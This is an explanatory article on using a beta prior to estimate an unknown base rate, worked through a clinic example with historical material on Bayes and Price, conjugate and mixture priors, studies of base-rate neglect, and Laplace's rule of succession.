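# The Beta Prior for an Unknown Base Rate: How Counts of Successes and Failures Update a Probability

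## An unknown base rate, counts and Bayes's rule

The beta prior is a standard statistical tool for reasoning about an unknown proportion, such as the share of patients who have a condition or the share of voters who support a candidate. A statistician describes the uncertainty about the proportion with a probability distribution, then revises that distribution as successes and failures come in. If the distribution belongs to the beta family, revising it only requires adding counts. The underlying idea dates from an essay by Thomas Bayes that Richard Price read to the Royal Society of London in December 1763.

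A clinic tests 20 patients for an infection and finds 3 positives. We assume that the test never errs and that the patients are a random sample from a much larger population. The unknown share of that population with the infection is the base rate, written θ (theta). Estimating θ from such counts is a common classroom problem, and UVA Engineering's course notes, *Bayesian Methods*, include a version with the same sample size.

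The observed fraction, 3/20 or 15%, is a reasonable single guess, but it doesn't show how far off it might be. A clinic with 30 positives among 200 patients would get the same 15% and have much better reason to believe it. The fraction also leaves out anything the doctors knew beforehand. If similar populations have mostly had rates nearer 10%, that should affect the estimate when the sample is only 20 people, and presumably affect it less when the sample is 2,000.

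### From a base rate to the counts

It is easier to start by treating θ as known. Each patient is a trial, and a trial is a success if it finds the feature being counted, which here is infection. The number of trials is n and the number of successes is x, so here n = 20 and x = 3.

Suppose the first three patients are positive and the other seventeen negative. If the patients' results are independent of one another and each has the same chance θ of being positive, the probability of that exact sequence is θ^3 (1 − θ)^17. Any other order of 3 positives and 17 negatives has the same probability, and there are 1,140 such orders. In general:

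P(x | θ) = C(n, x) θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x)

The vertical bar means "given", and C(n, x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) counts the orders. This is the binomial distribution. For 3 positives in 20 it gives:

- at θ = 0.05, 1,140 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^17 ≈ 0.060
- at θ = 0.15, 1,140 × 0.15^3 × 0.85^17 ≈ 0.243
- at θ = 0.30, 1,140 × 0.30^3 × 0.70^17 ≈ 0.072

The formula can be read in two ways that are easily confused. If θ is fixed and x runs from 0 to 20, the results are probabilities that add up to 1. If x is fixed at 3 and θ varies, as in the list above, the results are likelihoods, which need not add up to 1. A likelihood of 0.243 is the probability of the data if the base rate is 0.15, not the probability that the base rate is 0.15. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, complain that "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms in ordinary speech, and would have preferred "Bayes'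 term" if "likelihood" were not so well established.

The likelihood lets us compare values of θ. Three positives in 20 are about four times as probable at a base rate of 0.15 as at 0.05. For 30 positives in 200, the ratio is more than a million to one, because ten times the data raises it to the tenth power. The likelihood therefore accounts for the sample size, which is lost when the counts are reduced to the fraction 3/20.

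### Three possible base rates

To infer θ from the counts, the clinic needs a prior, which gives the probability of each possible base rate before any results are seen. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the base rate can only be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30. The doctors have mostly seen low rates in similar populations, so they give these values prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They then multiply each prior probability by the likelihood and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probabilities after the data.

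| Base rate θ | Prior | Likelihood of 3 in 20 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.243 | 0.073 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.116 | 1.00 |

Bayes's rule in the discrete case amounts to counting populations, which explains why it multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood. In a set of 1,000 populations, 600 might have a base rate of 0.05, 300 a rate of 0.15 and 100 a rate of 0.30. If 20 people were tested from each population, about 36 populations in the first group, 73 in the second and 7 in the third would have exactly 3 positives. Of these 116 populations that match the clinic's sample, 73, or 63%, have a base rate of 0.15.

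A base rate of 0.30 fits the data slightly better than 0.05 does, but it ends up far less probable because its prior probability was only a sixth as large. If the doctors had started with equal probabilities, the posterior would have been 0.16, 0.65 and 0.19, making 0.30 more probable than 0.05. The data determine how much the odds between two base rates shift, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds.

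Sometimes the prior comes from known facts and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Orloff and Bloom describe a drawer with five coins: two land heads with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.6, and one with probability 0.9. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses a head. The 0.9 coin has the highest likelihood, but the drawer holds only one, so the coin is more probably a 0.6 coin (probability 0.39) than the 0.9 coin (0.29). A second head makes the 0.9 coin the most probable, at 0.40, compared with 0.35 for a 0.6 coin.

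More often the prior is a judgement, and a few observations can overturn it even when it is fairly confident. *Bayes' Rule*, a chapter of the online textbook Bayes Rules, considers the chess champion Garry Kasparov's chance of winning a game in his 1997 rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Because Kasparov had won their 1996 match, the example starts with a probability of 0.65 that this chance was 0.8, 0.25 that it was 0.5, and 0.10 that it was 0.2. Kasparov then won one game of six. After this result, the probability that his chance was 0.8 falls to about 0.015, and the probability that it was 0.2 rises to about 0.62.

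### A base rate that can take any value

The problem with a grid like this is that any value it leaves out has a prior probability of zero, and zero times any likelihood is still zero. Since 0.12 is not on the grid, the clinic could never conclude that the base rate is 0.12, even if it tested everyone in the country.

The remedy is to let θ be any number from 0 to 1 and to treat it as a random variable, a quantity with a probability distribution over its possible values. The population has a single, fixed share of infected people, and the distribution describes what the clinic knows about that share. Statisticians have long argued over whether probability should be used to describe such knowledge.

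Because θ can now take infinitely many values, the clinic assigns probabilities to ranges rather than to single values. A density is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with a total area of 1 beneath it, and the probability that θ lies in some range is the area under the curve over that range. Under a flat density of height 1, the probability of a base rate between 0.10 and 0.20 is 0.10. The height of the curve is not a probability and can be greater than 1, as Bayes Rules' *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* points out. Height is useful only for comparing one value of θ with another.

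Write p(θ) for the prior density. Bayes's rule then becomes:

p(θ | x) = p(θ) P(x | θ) / ∫ p(t) P(x | t) dt, with the integral running from t = 0 to t = 1

Readers without calculus can think of this as the table above with many more rows. In *Conjugate priors*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) cut the interval into slices of tiny width dθ, give each slice a prior probability of p(θ) dθ, multiply by the likelihood and divide by the total. The integral is that total. It corresponds to the 0.116 in the clinic example, which was the overall probability of seeing exactly 3 positives, averaged over every base rate the prior allows.

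The integral does not depend on θ, so it affects only the scale of the posterior curve, not its shape. The factor 1,140 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For the clinic, the posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times θ^3 (1 − θ)^17. The area under this product can be awkward to find, but a beta prior makes it easy because the beta density is also proportional to a product of powers of θ and 1 − θ.

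### Bayes's table and Price's lottery

Bayes was a clergyman and mathematician, and his friend Price found the essay among his papers after his death. According to Stigler's *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), the cover of the 1764 offprints had a much bolder title than the journal version: *A Method of Calculating the Exact Probability of All Conclusions Founded on Induction*.

The mathematician Abraham de Moivre had already worked from a known chance to the proportion of successes likely over a very large number of trials. Price knew of nobody who had solved the converse problem, which Bayes sets at the start of *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. Given how many times an event has happened and failed, the reader is to find the chance that its probability lies "between any two degrees of probability that can be named". Bayes therefore wanted a probability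 for a range, which the clinic's 15% did not provide.

To solve it, Bayes imagined a square table so level that a ball thrown onto it is as likely to stop on any part as on any other of equal size. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, parallel to one side of the table. They then throw a second ball n times, and each throw that stops between the line and that side is a success. The chance of success on each throw, θ, is the distance from that side to the line as a fraction of the table's width. The first throw therefore sets θ for all the later ones, with every value equally likely. A person told only the numbers of successes and failures has to work out where the line is.

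Bayes proved that the probability of the line's lying between two given points is a ratio of two areas under a curve. Stanford's *Bayes' Ball Statistics* puts the result in modern notation. With a and b for the two points, as fractions of the table's width:

P(a < θ < b | x) = ∫ θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x) dθ from a to b, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

Suppose 3 of 20 throws had succeeded. The probability that the line lies between 10% and 20% of the way across the table would then be about 48%, up from 10% before any throws, and the probability that it lies beyond 20% would be 37%. So even in this simplified setup, 3 successes in 20 throws leave slightly less than an even chance that θ is within five percentage points of the observed rate of 0.15.

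With the table, as with the drawer of coins, a physical process produces the prior, so there is nothing to dispute. At the clinic, no first ball was thrown to set the rate. Bayes argued, in a note separate from the proofs, that we may treat an event we know nothing about beforehand as if such a throw had fixed its chance. The flat prior for an unknown proportion rests on that argument, not on the geometry.

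*Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) credits Price with roughly half of the essay's text, including the appendix that holds all the numerical examples. In one example, a person listens to a lottery being drawn without knowing its ratio of blanks to prizes. After hearing ten blanks and one prize, the listener guesses that the true ratio lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1. With a flat prior, the probability that this guess is right is only 0.077, or odds of about twelve to one against, even though the guess is centred on the observed ratio of 10 to 1.

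Price then kept the ratio of blanks to prizes at ten to one and increased the counts, so the ratio alone could not distinguish the cases. The chance is about 11% after 20 blanks and 2 prizes, about 15% after 40 and 4, and about 25% after 100 and 10. Price suspected that most people would expect higher figures.

For 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes, Bayes's essay gives a chance greater than 0.97421 that the ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and about 11.2 to 1, a slightly wider range than the original. This is usually retold as the chance for the original range rising to about 97%, but that chance, computed directly, is about 99.7%. Price had to settle for a lower bound because the exact method adds up a series that gets longer as the counts grow. He judged that even for 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes it "would require immense labour".

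## The beta distribution and how counts update it

The curve that gave Price so much work, θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x), has the shape of a beta density. The beta distributions are a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, and each has a density proportional to a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ. Two positive numbers, α (alpha) and β (beta), set the powers:

p(θ) = θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

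The shorthand for this distribution is Beta(α, β). The normalising constant, B(α, β), is the area under the numerator, so dividing by it gives the whole curve an area of 1:

B(α, β) = ∫ t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1) dt = Γ(α) Γ(β) / Γ(α + β), with the integral running from t = 0 to t = 1

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For any positive z, Γ(z + 1) = z Γ(z), and for a positive whole number k, Γ(k) = (k − 1)!.

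Suppose the clinic's doctors have mostly seen infection rates near 10% in similar populations, so they choose Beta(2, 18) as their prior. Then 1/B(2, 18) = 19! / (1! × 17!) = 342, and the density is 342 θ (1 − θ)^17. The density is zero at θ = 0, rises quickly to a peak near θ = 0.056, and then falls in a long tail to the right.

The centre and spread of any beta distribution follow from α and β:

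- mean = α / (α + β)
- variance = αβ / ((α + β)^2 (α + β + 1))
- mode = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2), if α and β are both greater than 1

The mean is the average of θ weighted by its density. Multiplying the density by θ raises the first exponent by one, so the mean is B(α + 1, β) / B(α, β), which the rule Γ(z + 1) = z Γ(z) reduces to α / (α + β). The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The mode is the value of θ where the density peaks. Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.065. Its mean is higher than its mode because it has a long right tail.

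### Shapes and the prior count

The family is flexible enough to describe quite different states of knowledge.

| Parameters | Shape of the density | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both equal to 1 | Flat | Beta(1, 1), the prior for Bayes's table |
| Both greater than 1 | One hump | Beta(5, 5), centred on 0.5; Beta(20, 20), with the same centre and about half the spread |
| Both less than 1 | U-shaped, highest at the two ends | Beta(1/2, 1/2) |
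| One greater than 1, the other 1 or less | J-shaped, highest at one end | Beta(1, 10), highest at 0; Beta(14, 1), highest at 1 |

A U-shaped prior suits someone who expects a bag of red and blue chips to be nearly all one colour but doesn't know which.

A beta prior is often easier to think about in terms of its mean, α / (α + β), and its prior count, α + β. Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 0.10 and a prior count of 20, while Beta(20, 180) has the same mean but a prior count of 200. For a mean m, the variance is m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1), so among priors with the same mean, a larger prior count makes the curve narrower. The standard deviation is 0.065 for Beta(2, 18) and 0.021 for Beta(20, 180).

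### Adding the counts

Suppose the prior is Beta(α, β) and the clinic finds x positives among n patients. Below, ∝ means "is proportional to".

p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) × P(x | θ)

= [θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)] × [C(n, x) θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x)]

∝ θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1) × θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x)

= θ^(α + x − 1) (1 − θ)^(β + n − x − 1)

The first line is Bayes's rule without its denominator, and the second fills in the beta density and the binomial likelihood. The third drops B(α, β) and C(n, x), since neither contains θ, and the last adds the exponents. The result is the numerator of the Beta(α + x, β + n − x) density. Only one constant can give that curve an area of 1, as Orloff and Bloom stress, so the posterior must be that distribution, and we don't need to compute the integral in Bayes's rule.

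For the clinic, 3 positives and 17 negatives turn Beta(2, 18) into Beta(5, 35).

| | Prior, Beta(2, 18) | Posterior, Beta(5, 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Mode | 0.056 | 0.105 |
| Standard deviation | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| Probability that θ is below 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Probability that θ is between 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Probability that θ is above 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The data move a good deal of probability from rates below 10% to rates between 10% and 20%, but barely change the probability of a rate above 20%. With the flat prior of Bayes's table, the same 3 successes in 20 give a 37% probability that θ is above 0.20, so the doctors' prior makes a large difference at this sample size.

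### How much weight the prior gets

The posterior mean is (α + x) / (α + β + n). Splitting the fraction in two shows where it comes from:

posterior mean = [(α + β) / (α + β + n)] × [α / (α + β)] + [n / (α + β + n)] × [x / n]

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion, and the weights are in the ratio of α + β to n. The clinic's prior count and sample size are both 20, so its posterior mean, 0.125, is exactly halfway between 0.10 and 0.15. Other priors with a mean of 0.10 give different answers from the same data:

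| Prior | Prior count | Weight on the data | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 2 | 0.91 | 0.145 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 20 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Beta(20, 180) | 200 | 0.09 | 0.105 |

Bayes Rules applies the same update to an election. Thirty old polls put a candidate's support at about 45%, which the textbook represents with a Beta(45, 55) prior. A new poll then finds 30 supporters among 50 voters, or 60%. The prior counts total 100, twice the size of the new poll, so the mean moves one third of the way from 0.45 to 0.60. The posterior is Beta(75, 75), with a mean of 0.50.

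For any fixed prior, the weight on the data approaches 1 as n grows. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, another chapter of Bayes Rules, gives an example in which several people start with a Beta(14, 1) prior for the share of films that pass the Bechdel test. A film passes if two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man. The prior mean is 0.93. It falls to 0.71 for someone who sees 6 of 13 films pass, and to 0.53 for someone who sees 46 of 99 pass. Both samples have a pass rate of about 46%, but the smaller one gets less weight than the prior because its 13 films are fewer than the prior count of 15.

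The prior count, α + β, is the prior's exact weight only in the posterior mean. The posterior mode is also a weighted average, but its weight on the prior mode is α + β − 2. A flat prior therefore has no effect on the mode but counts as two observations in the mean. Under a flat prior, the clinic's posterior mode would be the observed 3/20, or 0.15, and its posterior mean would be 4/22, or 0.18. In general, the mean would be (x + 1) / (n + 2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. Whether a flat prior carries "no information" depends on the summary of the posterior.

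### One patient at a time

The clinic could also update after every patient. Each positive adds 1 to α, each negative adds 1 to β, and the posterior after one patient becomes the prior for the next. If the three positives come first, the mean rises from 0.10 to 0.217, then falls to 0.125 after the seventeen negatives. If the negatives come first, the mean falls to 0.054, then rises to 0.125 after the positives. Either way, the clinic ends with Beta(5, 35), the same posterior it would get by entering all 20 results at once.

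The order of the results does not matter for other priors either. Each positive multiplies the density by θ and each negative multiplies it by 1 − θ, and the product is the same in any order. Rescaling the curve after each patient, instead of once at the end, gives the same final curve because the scaling factors do not depend on θ.

Bayes Rules! gives a proof along these lines, but it adds an assumption that the argument does not need and that is false for this model. It assumes that two results are independent even when θ is unknown. They are independent only given θ, because when θ is unknown, a first positive raises the doctors' estimate of θ and so makes a second positive more probable.

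The textbook's own example uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the most severe electric shock. It imagines a psychologist who starts with Beta(1, 10), expecting few people to obey, and who sees the results over three days:

| Day | Gave the most severe shock | Posterior | Posterior if the days are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | Beta(2, 19) | Beta(9, 12) |
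| 2 | 17 of 20 | Beta(19, 22) | Beta(26, 15) |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | Beta(27, 24) | Beta(27, 24) |

(In the reversed version, the 8 of 10 come on the first day and the 1 of 10 on the last.) The beta update uses only the totals. A reader who saw 1 in 10 followed by 17 in 20 might wonder whether the experiment had changed overnight, but the update doesn't account for that possibility. Likewise, if all three of the clinic's positives arrived on one morning, a doctor might suspect an outbreak, but the posterior would still be Beta(5, 35).

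### When a result makes the estimate less certain

More data usually narrows the distribution, but a surprising result can widen it. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.090. If the first patient is positive, the posterior is Beta(2, 9), and the standard deviation rises to 0.111.

The formula m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1) explains why. The denominator goes from 11 to 12, which by itself would reduce the variance. But the mean also goes from 0.10 to 0.18, and m(1 − m) increases as the mean gets closer to one half, here from 0.09 to about 0.15. The numerator increases proportionally more than the denominator, so the variance rises. The imaginary psychologist's standard deviation also rose on the second day of Milgram's experiment, from 0.063 to 0.077 after 20 more observations.

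A single observation can increase the variance of a beta distribution, but on average it reduces it. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the first patient has a 10% chance of being positive, which would raise the variance from 0.0082 to 0.0124, and a 90% chance of being negative, which would lower it to 0.0069. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.0074. In general, the expected variance after one more observation is the current variance multiplied by (α + β) / (α + β + 1).

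Some other standard models behave differently. Orloff and Bloom show that if measurement error is normally distributed with a known variance, and the prior for the unknown quantity is also normal, every measurement reduces that quantity's variance by an amount that doesn't depend on the value measured. In *Posterior variance*, Cook suggests keeping the two models parallel by defining precision as the weight on the current mean in the next update, a weight that always rises. For a beta distribution that weight is α + β, so after a surprising result, the clinic has a wider curve but gives its current estimate more weight against the next patient.

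### Conjugate priors

The beta distribution is a conjugate prior for binomial data, which means that the posterior is also a beta distribution and updating changes only the parameters. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer introduced the term "conjugate prior" and the general method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

Raiffa and Schlaifer's motive was practical. In *The Early Statistical Years*, Fienberg (2008) interviewed Raiffa about the period. Schlaifer had trained as a historian of the classical world and had taken only one mathematics course when the school asked him to teach statistics. He read the standard works and decided that they did not address a business manager's main problem, making decisions under uncertainty. He and Raiffa then taught statistics with judgemental probabilities, and one objection was that the approach was too hard. They wanted updating to be a matter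 of algebra, so they looked for priors that would keep their form when multiplied by the likelihood.

This works when a fixed number of summary figures contains all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, however large the sample. For the clinic, the two figures are the counts of positives and negatives. Fienberg told Raiffa that special cases of the method went back at least to the nineteenth century, but that he had found no other source that gave it in full generality. Raiffa said the idea had seemed natural.

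Conjugacy removes the integral in the denominator of Bayes's rule and gives the posterior mean and variance by simple arithmetic. Finding the probability that θ lies between, say, 0.10 and 0.20 still takes a sum or a numerical approximation, as it did for Price, but any statistical package now does this instantly. A computer can also handle a non-conjugate prior for a single proportion by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into a few thousand slices, so the clinic needs conjugacy much less than Raiffa's students did.

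Conjugacy is no evidence that a prior is right. *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* says that a prior has to describe what the experimenter knew before the experiment, and that being easy to update is not enough. If the doctors' experience doesn't look like any beta distribution, they should not use one just because the sums are easy.

*Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* (Diaconis and Ylvisaker, 1979) gives a way to build other conjugate families from the beta family. Multiplying every beta density by the same positive, bounded function h(θ), and rescaling each result to have an area of 1, produces a new family that is also conjugate. After x successes and n − x failures, a prior proportional to h(θ) θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1) becomes a posterior proportional to h(θ) θ^(α + x − 1) (1 − θ)^(β + n − x − 1), because updating leaves h(θ) unchanged. So h could be a wavy curve that favours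 base rates of 3%, 13%, 23% and so on for no reason, and updating would still consist of adding the counts to α and β. Notes from the University of Minnesota point out that the family of all distributions is also conjugate, which is true but doesn't help with the arithmetic.

The same algebra works if h is zero over part of the range, but then the prior has the same defect as the grid of three base rates. *Bayes Rules!* describes a researcher who is certain that no more than 25% of people would obey in Milgram's experiment, and who spreads the prior evenly between 0 and 0.25. This prior is Beta(1, 1) multiplied by a function that is constant up to 0.25 and zero beyond it. After 8 of 10 participants obey, the posterior concentrates just below 0.25. The ordinary beta priors avoid this problem because their densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1. Unlike most of these rival families,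 they also make the posterior mean a straight-line function of the number of successes, but someone still has to argue that the doctors' knowledge justifies a straight line.

### Mixtures of beta distributions

A mixture of beta distributions can express some prior knowledge that a single one can't. UBC's *Mixture priors* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either about one third of the time or about two thirds of the time. A single beta distribution can't have two humps inside the interval, but a mixture can. With half the weight on Beta(10, 20) and half on Beta(20, 10), the prior density is the average of the two curves.

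Mixtures update almost as easily as single beta distributions. Each component gains the observed successes and failures as usual, and the weights change according to how probable the data were under each component. For component k:

new weight ∝ old weight × C(n, x) B(α_k + x, β_k + n − x) / B(α_k, β_k)

The expression after the multiplication sign is the probability of x successes in n trials, averaged over the values of θ in that component. Dividing the new weights by their total then makes them add up to 1. The calculation is the same as in the clinic's table of three possible base rates, except that each row is now a distribution rather than a single rate.

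*Using a Mixture of Conjugate Priors* (2007) gives the example of a coin that may be fair or may favour heads. The prior puts half its weight on Beta(20, 20) and half on Beta(30, 10). After the coin lands heads 20 times in 30, the components become Beta(40, 30) and Beta(50, 20). The data are about 1.9 times as probable under Beta(30, 10) as under Beta(20, 20), so the weight of the biased component rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

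A mixture can also guard against a prior that doesn't fit the clinic's population. Suppose the doctors put 90% of the weight on Beta(2, 18) and 10% on the flat Beta(1, 1). The probability of three positives in 20 is 0.135 under Beta(2, 18) and 0.048 under the flat prior, so the flat component's weight falls to about 4%. The posterior mean is 0.127, almost the same as the 0.125 from Beta(2, 18) alone.

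If 12 of the 20 patients had been positive, the posterior mean would have been 0.58 with the mixture and 0.35 with Beta(2, 18) alone. That result has a probability of only 0.0002 under Beta(2, 18), so the flat component's weight would have risen from 10% to 96%. The estimate of 0.35 is far from both the doctors' experience and the 60% in the sample. A single beta prior averages the prior mean and the sample rate in proportions that don't depend on how much they disagree, while a mixture can shift most of the weight away from a component that fits the data badly.

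The components can come from different people. In *This Prior Distribution is Fine*, four forecasters each have a prior about how often the writer makes pancakes with bacon, and each prior starts with a weight of one quarter. Two of the four predict the first eight pancakes relatively poorly, so their share of the combined forecast shrinks.

### How people weigh priors and data

Psychologists have tested whether people follow a rule like this, and the weighted average can describe two mistakes. Someone who gives too little weight to α + β neglects the prior, and someone who gives too little weight to n is conservative towards the data. Psychologists usually call the first mistake "base rate neglect", because in many of their problems the experimenter supplies a base rate as the prior information. For the clinic, the base rate is the unknown, so "neglect of the prior" is a clearer name.

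A single estimate cannot show whether someone gave the prior too little weight or the data too much. For example, a doctor might start with Beta(2, 18), see 3 positives in 20 patients and estimate 0.14 instead of 0.125. The doctor may have treated the prior as worth 5 observations instead of 20, which gives Beta(3.5, 21.5), or treated the 20 patients as if they were 80, which gives Beta(14, 86). Both distributions have a mean of 0.14, but their standard deviations are 0.068 and 0.035. A doctor who halved both weights would get the correct mean, and the mistake would show only in the excessive width of the distribution.

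Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, therefore asked people for whole distributions. They also point out that a prior mean is not enough to determine the correct answer. Beta(0.25, 0.5) and Beta(2, 4) both have a mean of one third, but after one success their means are 0.71 and 0.43. (The paper prints 0.74 for the larger figure, apparently a slip, since 1.25/1.75 is 0.71.)

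Participants in the online experiments saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips. They reported a distribution by adjusting eleven bars, one for each share of red chips from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the main condition of the first experiment, 107 people drew a prior, saw five chips, drew a posterior, looked at as many more chips as they liked and then drew another posterior. The chips appeared to be picked at random, but every group of five contained four red chips and one blue. Two other groups of participants drew only a posterior, and their posteriors closely matched those from the main condition, so drawing a prior did not seem to change people's later answers.

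The researchers then fitted two numbers to each person's answers. The prior weight, w, mixes the person's stated prior with a flat one:

prior used = w × stated prior + (1 − w) × flat prior

A person used the stated prior in full if w is 1 and ignored it if w is 0. The data weight, g, multiplies the numbers of red and blue chips in the likelihood, so a g of 0.5 means that ten chips had the effect of five. Values of g below 1 indicate conservatism. The paper calls these weights β and γ, but its β is unrelated to the second parameter of a beta distribution. The prior weight measures the same kind of neglect as a discount on the prior count, but the two are not quite the same because the prior weight produces a mixture like the clinic's hedged prior.

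With no information about the bag, people on average drew a fairly flat prior with a small peak at 50% red. After five chips, 51% had a w below 0.1, meaning they almost completely ignored their own prior, and only 18% had a w above 0.9. About half were also conservative. The best fit to the average curve after five chips was w = 0 and g = 0.55, as if people had started from a flat prior and seen fewer than three chips.

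Perhaps people had little faith in priors they had just invented. In the second experiment, Howe and colleagues supplied the prior and told people it came from an earlier participant. One group of 121 people saw a prior that peaked at 80% red. Their average curve gave a w of 0.39, so the prior had some influence on average, but 39% of the group still had a w below 0.1. These figures deserve some caution because the prior peaked at exactly the proportion of red chips in the data, and the method separates the two weights best when the prior and the data disagree.

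The third experiment was a better test. The researchers gave 133 people the average prior from the first experiment, while another group had to draw their own.

| | Drew their own prior | Received a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight w for the average curve | 0 | 0.32 |
| Nearly ignored the prior (w below 0.1) | 44% | 26% |
| Used it almost fully (w above 0.9) | 23% | 41% |
| Conservative towards the data (g below 1) | 52% | 71% |

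The average priors in the two groups were very similar, so the difference in how people used them is good evidence that people take a prior more seriously when someone gives it to them, but it doesn't show why. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been less sure of their own priors than their drawings implied, or may have found a flat prior easier to work with. If people were less sure, part of the apparent neglect would come from how they drew the prior rather than how they updated it.

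Howe and colleagues expected the two mistakes to trade off within individuals, but found no clear relationship between w and g in any of the experiments. They infer that separate mental processes control them. That conclusion seems too strong, because the correlations come from groups of little more than a hundred people, and one correlation (0.18, after people had seen as many chips as they wanted) was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers' method recovered known weights from simulated answers very accurately, but the simulated people followed the two-number model exactly, and real people moving eleven sliders may not.

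## Predicting the next cases

The clinic has recorded 3 positives in 20 patients. Its doctors may care more about how likely the next patient is to be infected, or how many courses of treatment to order for the next 20, than about θ itself.

If the doctors knew θ, the probability that the next patient is positive would simply be θ. Since they don't, they average θ over their posterior, giving each value the weight that the data have left it. The result is the predictive probability. With the three possible base rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, whose posterior probabilities were 0.31, 0.63 and 0.06, the average is about 0.128. With a beta prior, the average is the posterior mean:

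P(next patient positive | x) = ∫ θ p(θ | x) dθ = (α + x) / (α + β + n), with the integral running from θ = 0 to θ = 1

For the Beta(2, 18) prior this is 5/40, or 0.125.

Pierre-Simon Laplace listed this averaging step among ten general principles of probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). His example is an urn with two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. If both balls are white, that result was certain, and if only one is white, it had a probability of 1/4. Laplace treats the two cases as equally likely beforehand, so their posterior probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The probability that the third draw is also white is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

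Someone who simply adopted the likelier hypothesis would have been certain that a third ball would be white. Fortini and Petrone (2024) draw the same contrast more generally in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. Standard frequentist prediction plugs an estimate of the parameter into the model, while Bayesian prediction averages over all the values the parameter might have.

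### Laplace's rule of succession

With a flat prior, α and β are both 1, and the predictive probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which gave 4/22 for the clinic's data:

P(next trial succeeds | x successes in n trials) = (x + 1) / (n + 2)

After n successes in a row, the rule of succession gives (n + 1) / (n + 2). Laplace applied this formula to the rising of the sun, which set off a long debate. Some writers, including Jacobs (2025) in *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions*, also use the name for the mean after any Bayesian update, such as (α + x) / (α + β + n).

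Bayes's table gives a proof of the rule without calculus. The first ball fixes the line, and 20 more balls follow, of which 3 stop on the success side. Across the table, those 21 balls leave 22 gaps, counting the two at the edges. All the balls land in the same way, so the next ball is equally likely to fall into any of the 22 gaps. The three balls on the success side make four gaps there, so the probability of another success is 4/22.

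Gnedin (2026), in *Exchangeable testing against an unknown benchmark*, extends this argument to priors that are not flat. In one example, four players of unknown strength meet in pairs, and the weaker of the two winners becomes the benchmark. New players then arrive one at a time, and a trial succeeds if the newcomer beats the benchmark. After A wins and B losses, the next newcomer wins with probability

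(A + 2)(A + 2B + 7) / [(A + B + 5)(A + 2B + 6)]

The benchmark is second among the four players with probability 2/3 and third with probability 1/3, so the prior is a mixture of Beta(2, 3) and Beta(3, 2) with those weights. The probability of a win on the next trial starts at 7/15 and falls to 0.205 after 3 wins and 17 losses, compared with 0.182 under Laplace's rule. With a mixture like this, the next-trial probability is no longer a simple ratio of counts. Gnedin notes that if this probability is always a ratio of linear functions of the two counts, the prior has to be a beta distribution.

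### Why one prediction needs only the mean

The predictive probability for the next case depends only on the distribution's mean, not on its spread. A doctor with a Beta(2, 18) distribution, a doctor with Beta(20, 180) and a doctor who is certain that θ is 0.10 all give the next patient a 10% chance of being positive. This is because the probability of one success is θ itself, and averaging θ over the distribution gives the mean. The spread would matter if the quantity being averaged were θ² or θ(1 − θ).

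*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) states the principle that a probability must equal the expectation of the probabilities one thinks might be correct. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) draws the consequence that nobody could tell from a rational person's bets on a single event whether that person had a whole distribution over chances or only its mean. For example, someone who had to bet on one toss of a suspect coin, with no idea which way it might be biased, would bet as if it were fair.

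Before seeing more results, the doctors give every future patient, whether the next or the hundredth, the same 12.5% chance of a positive result. They expect to revise this figure as results come in, but the possible revisions average out when weighted by their probabilities. One more positive would raise the figure to 6/41 and one more negative would lower it to 5/41, and 0.125 × 6/41 + 0.875 × 5/41 = 0.125.

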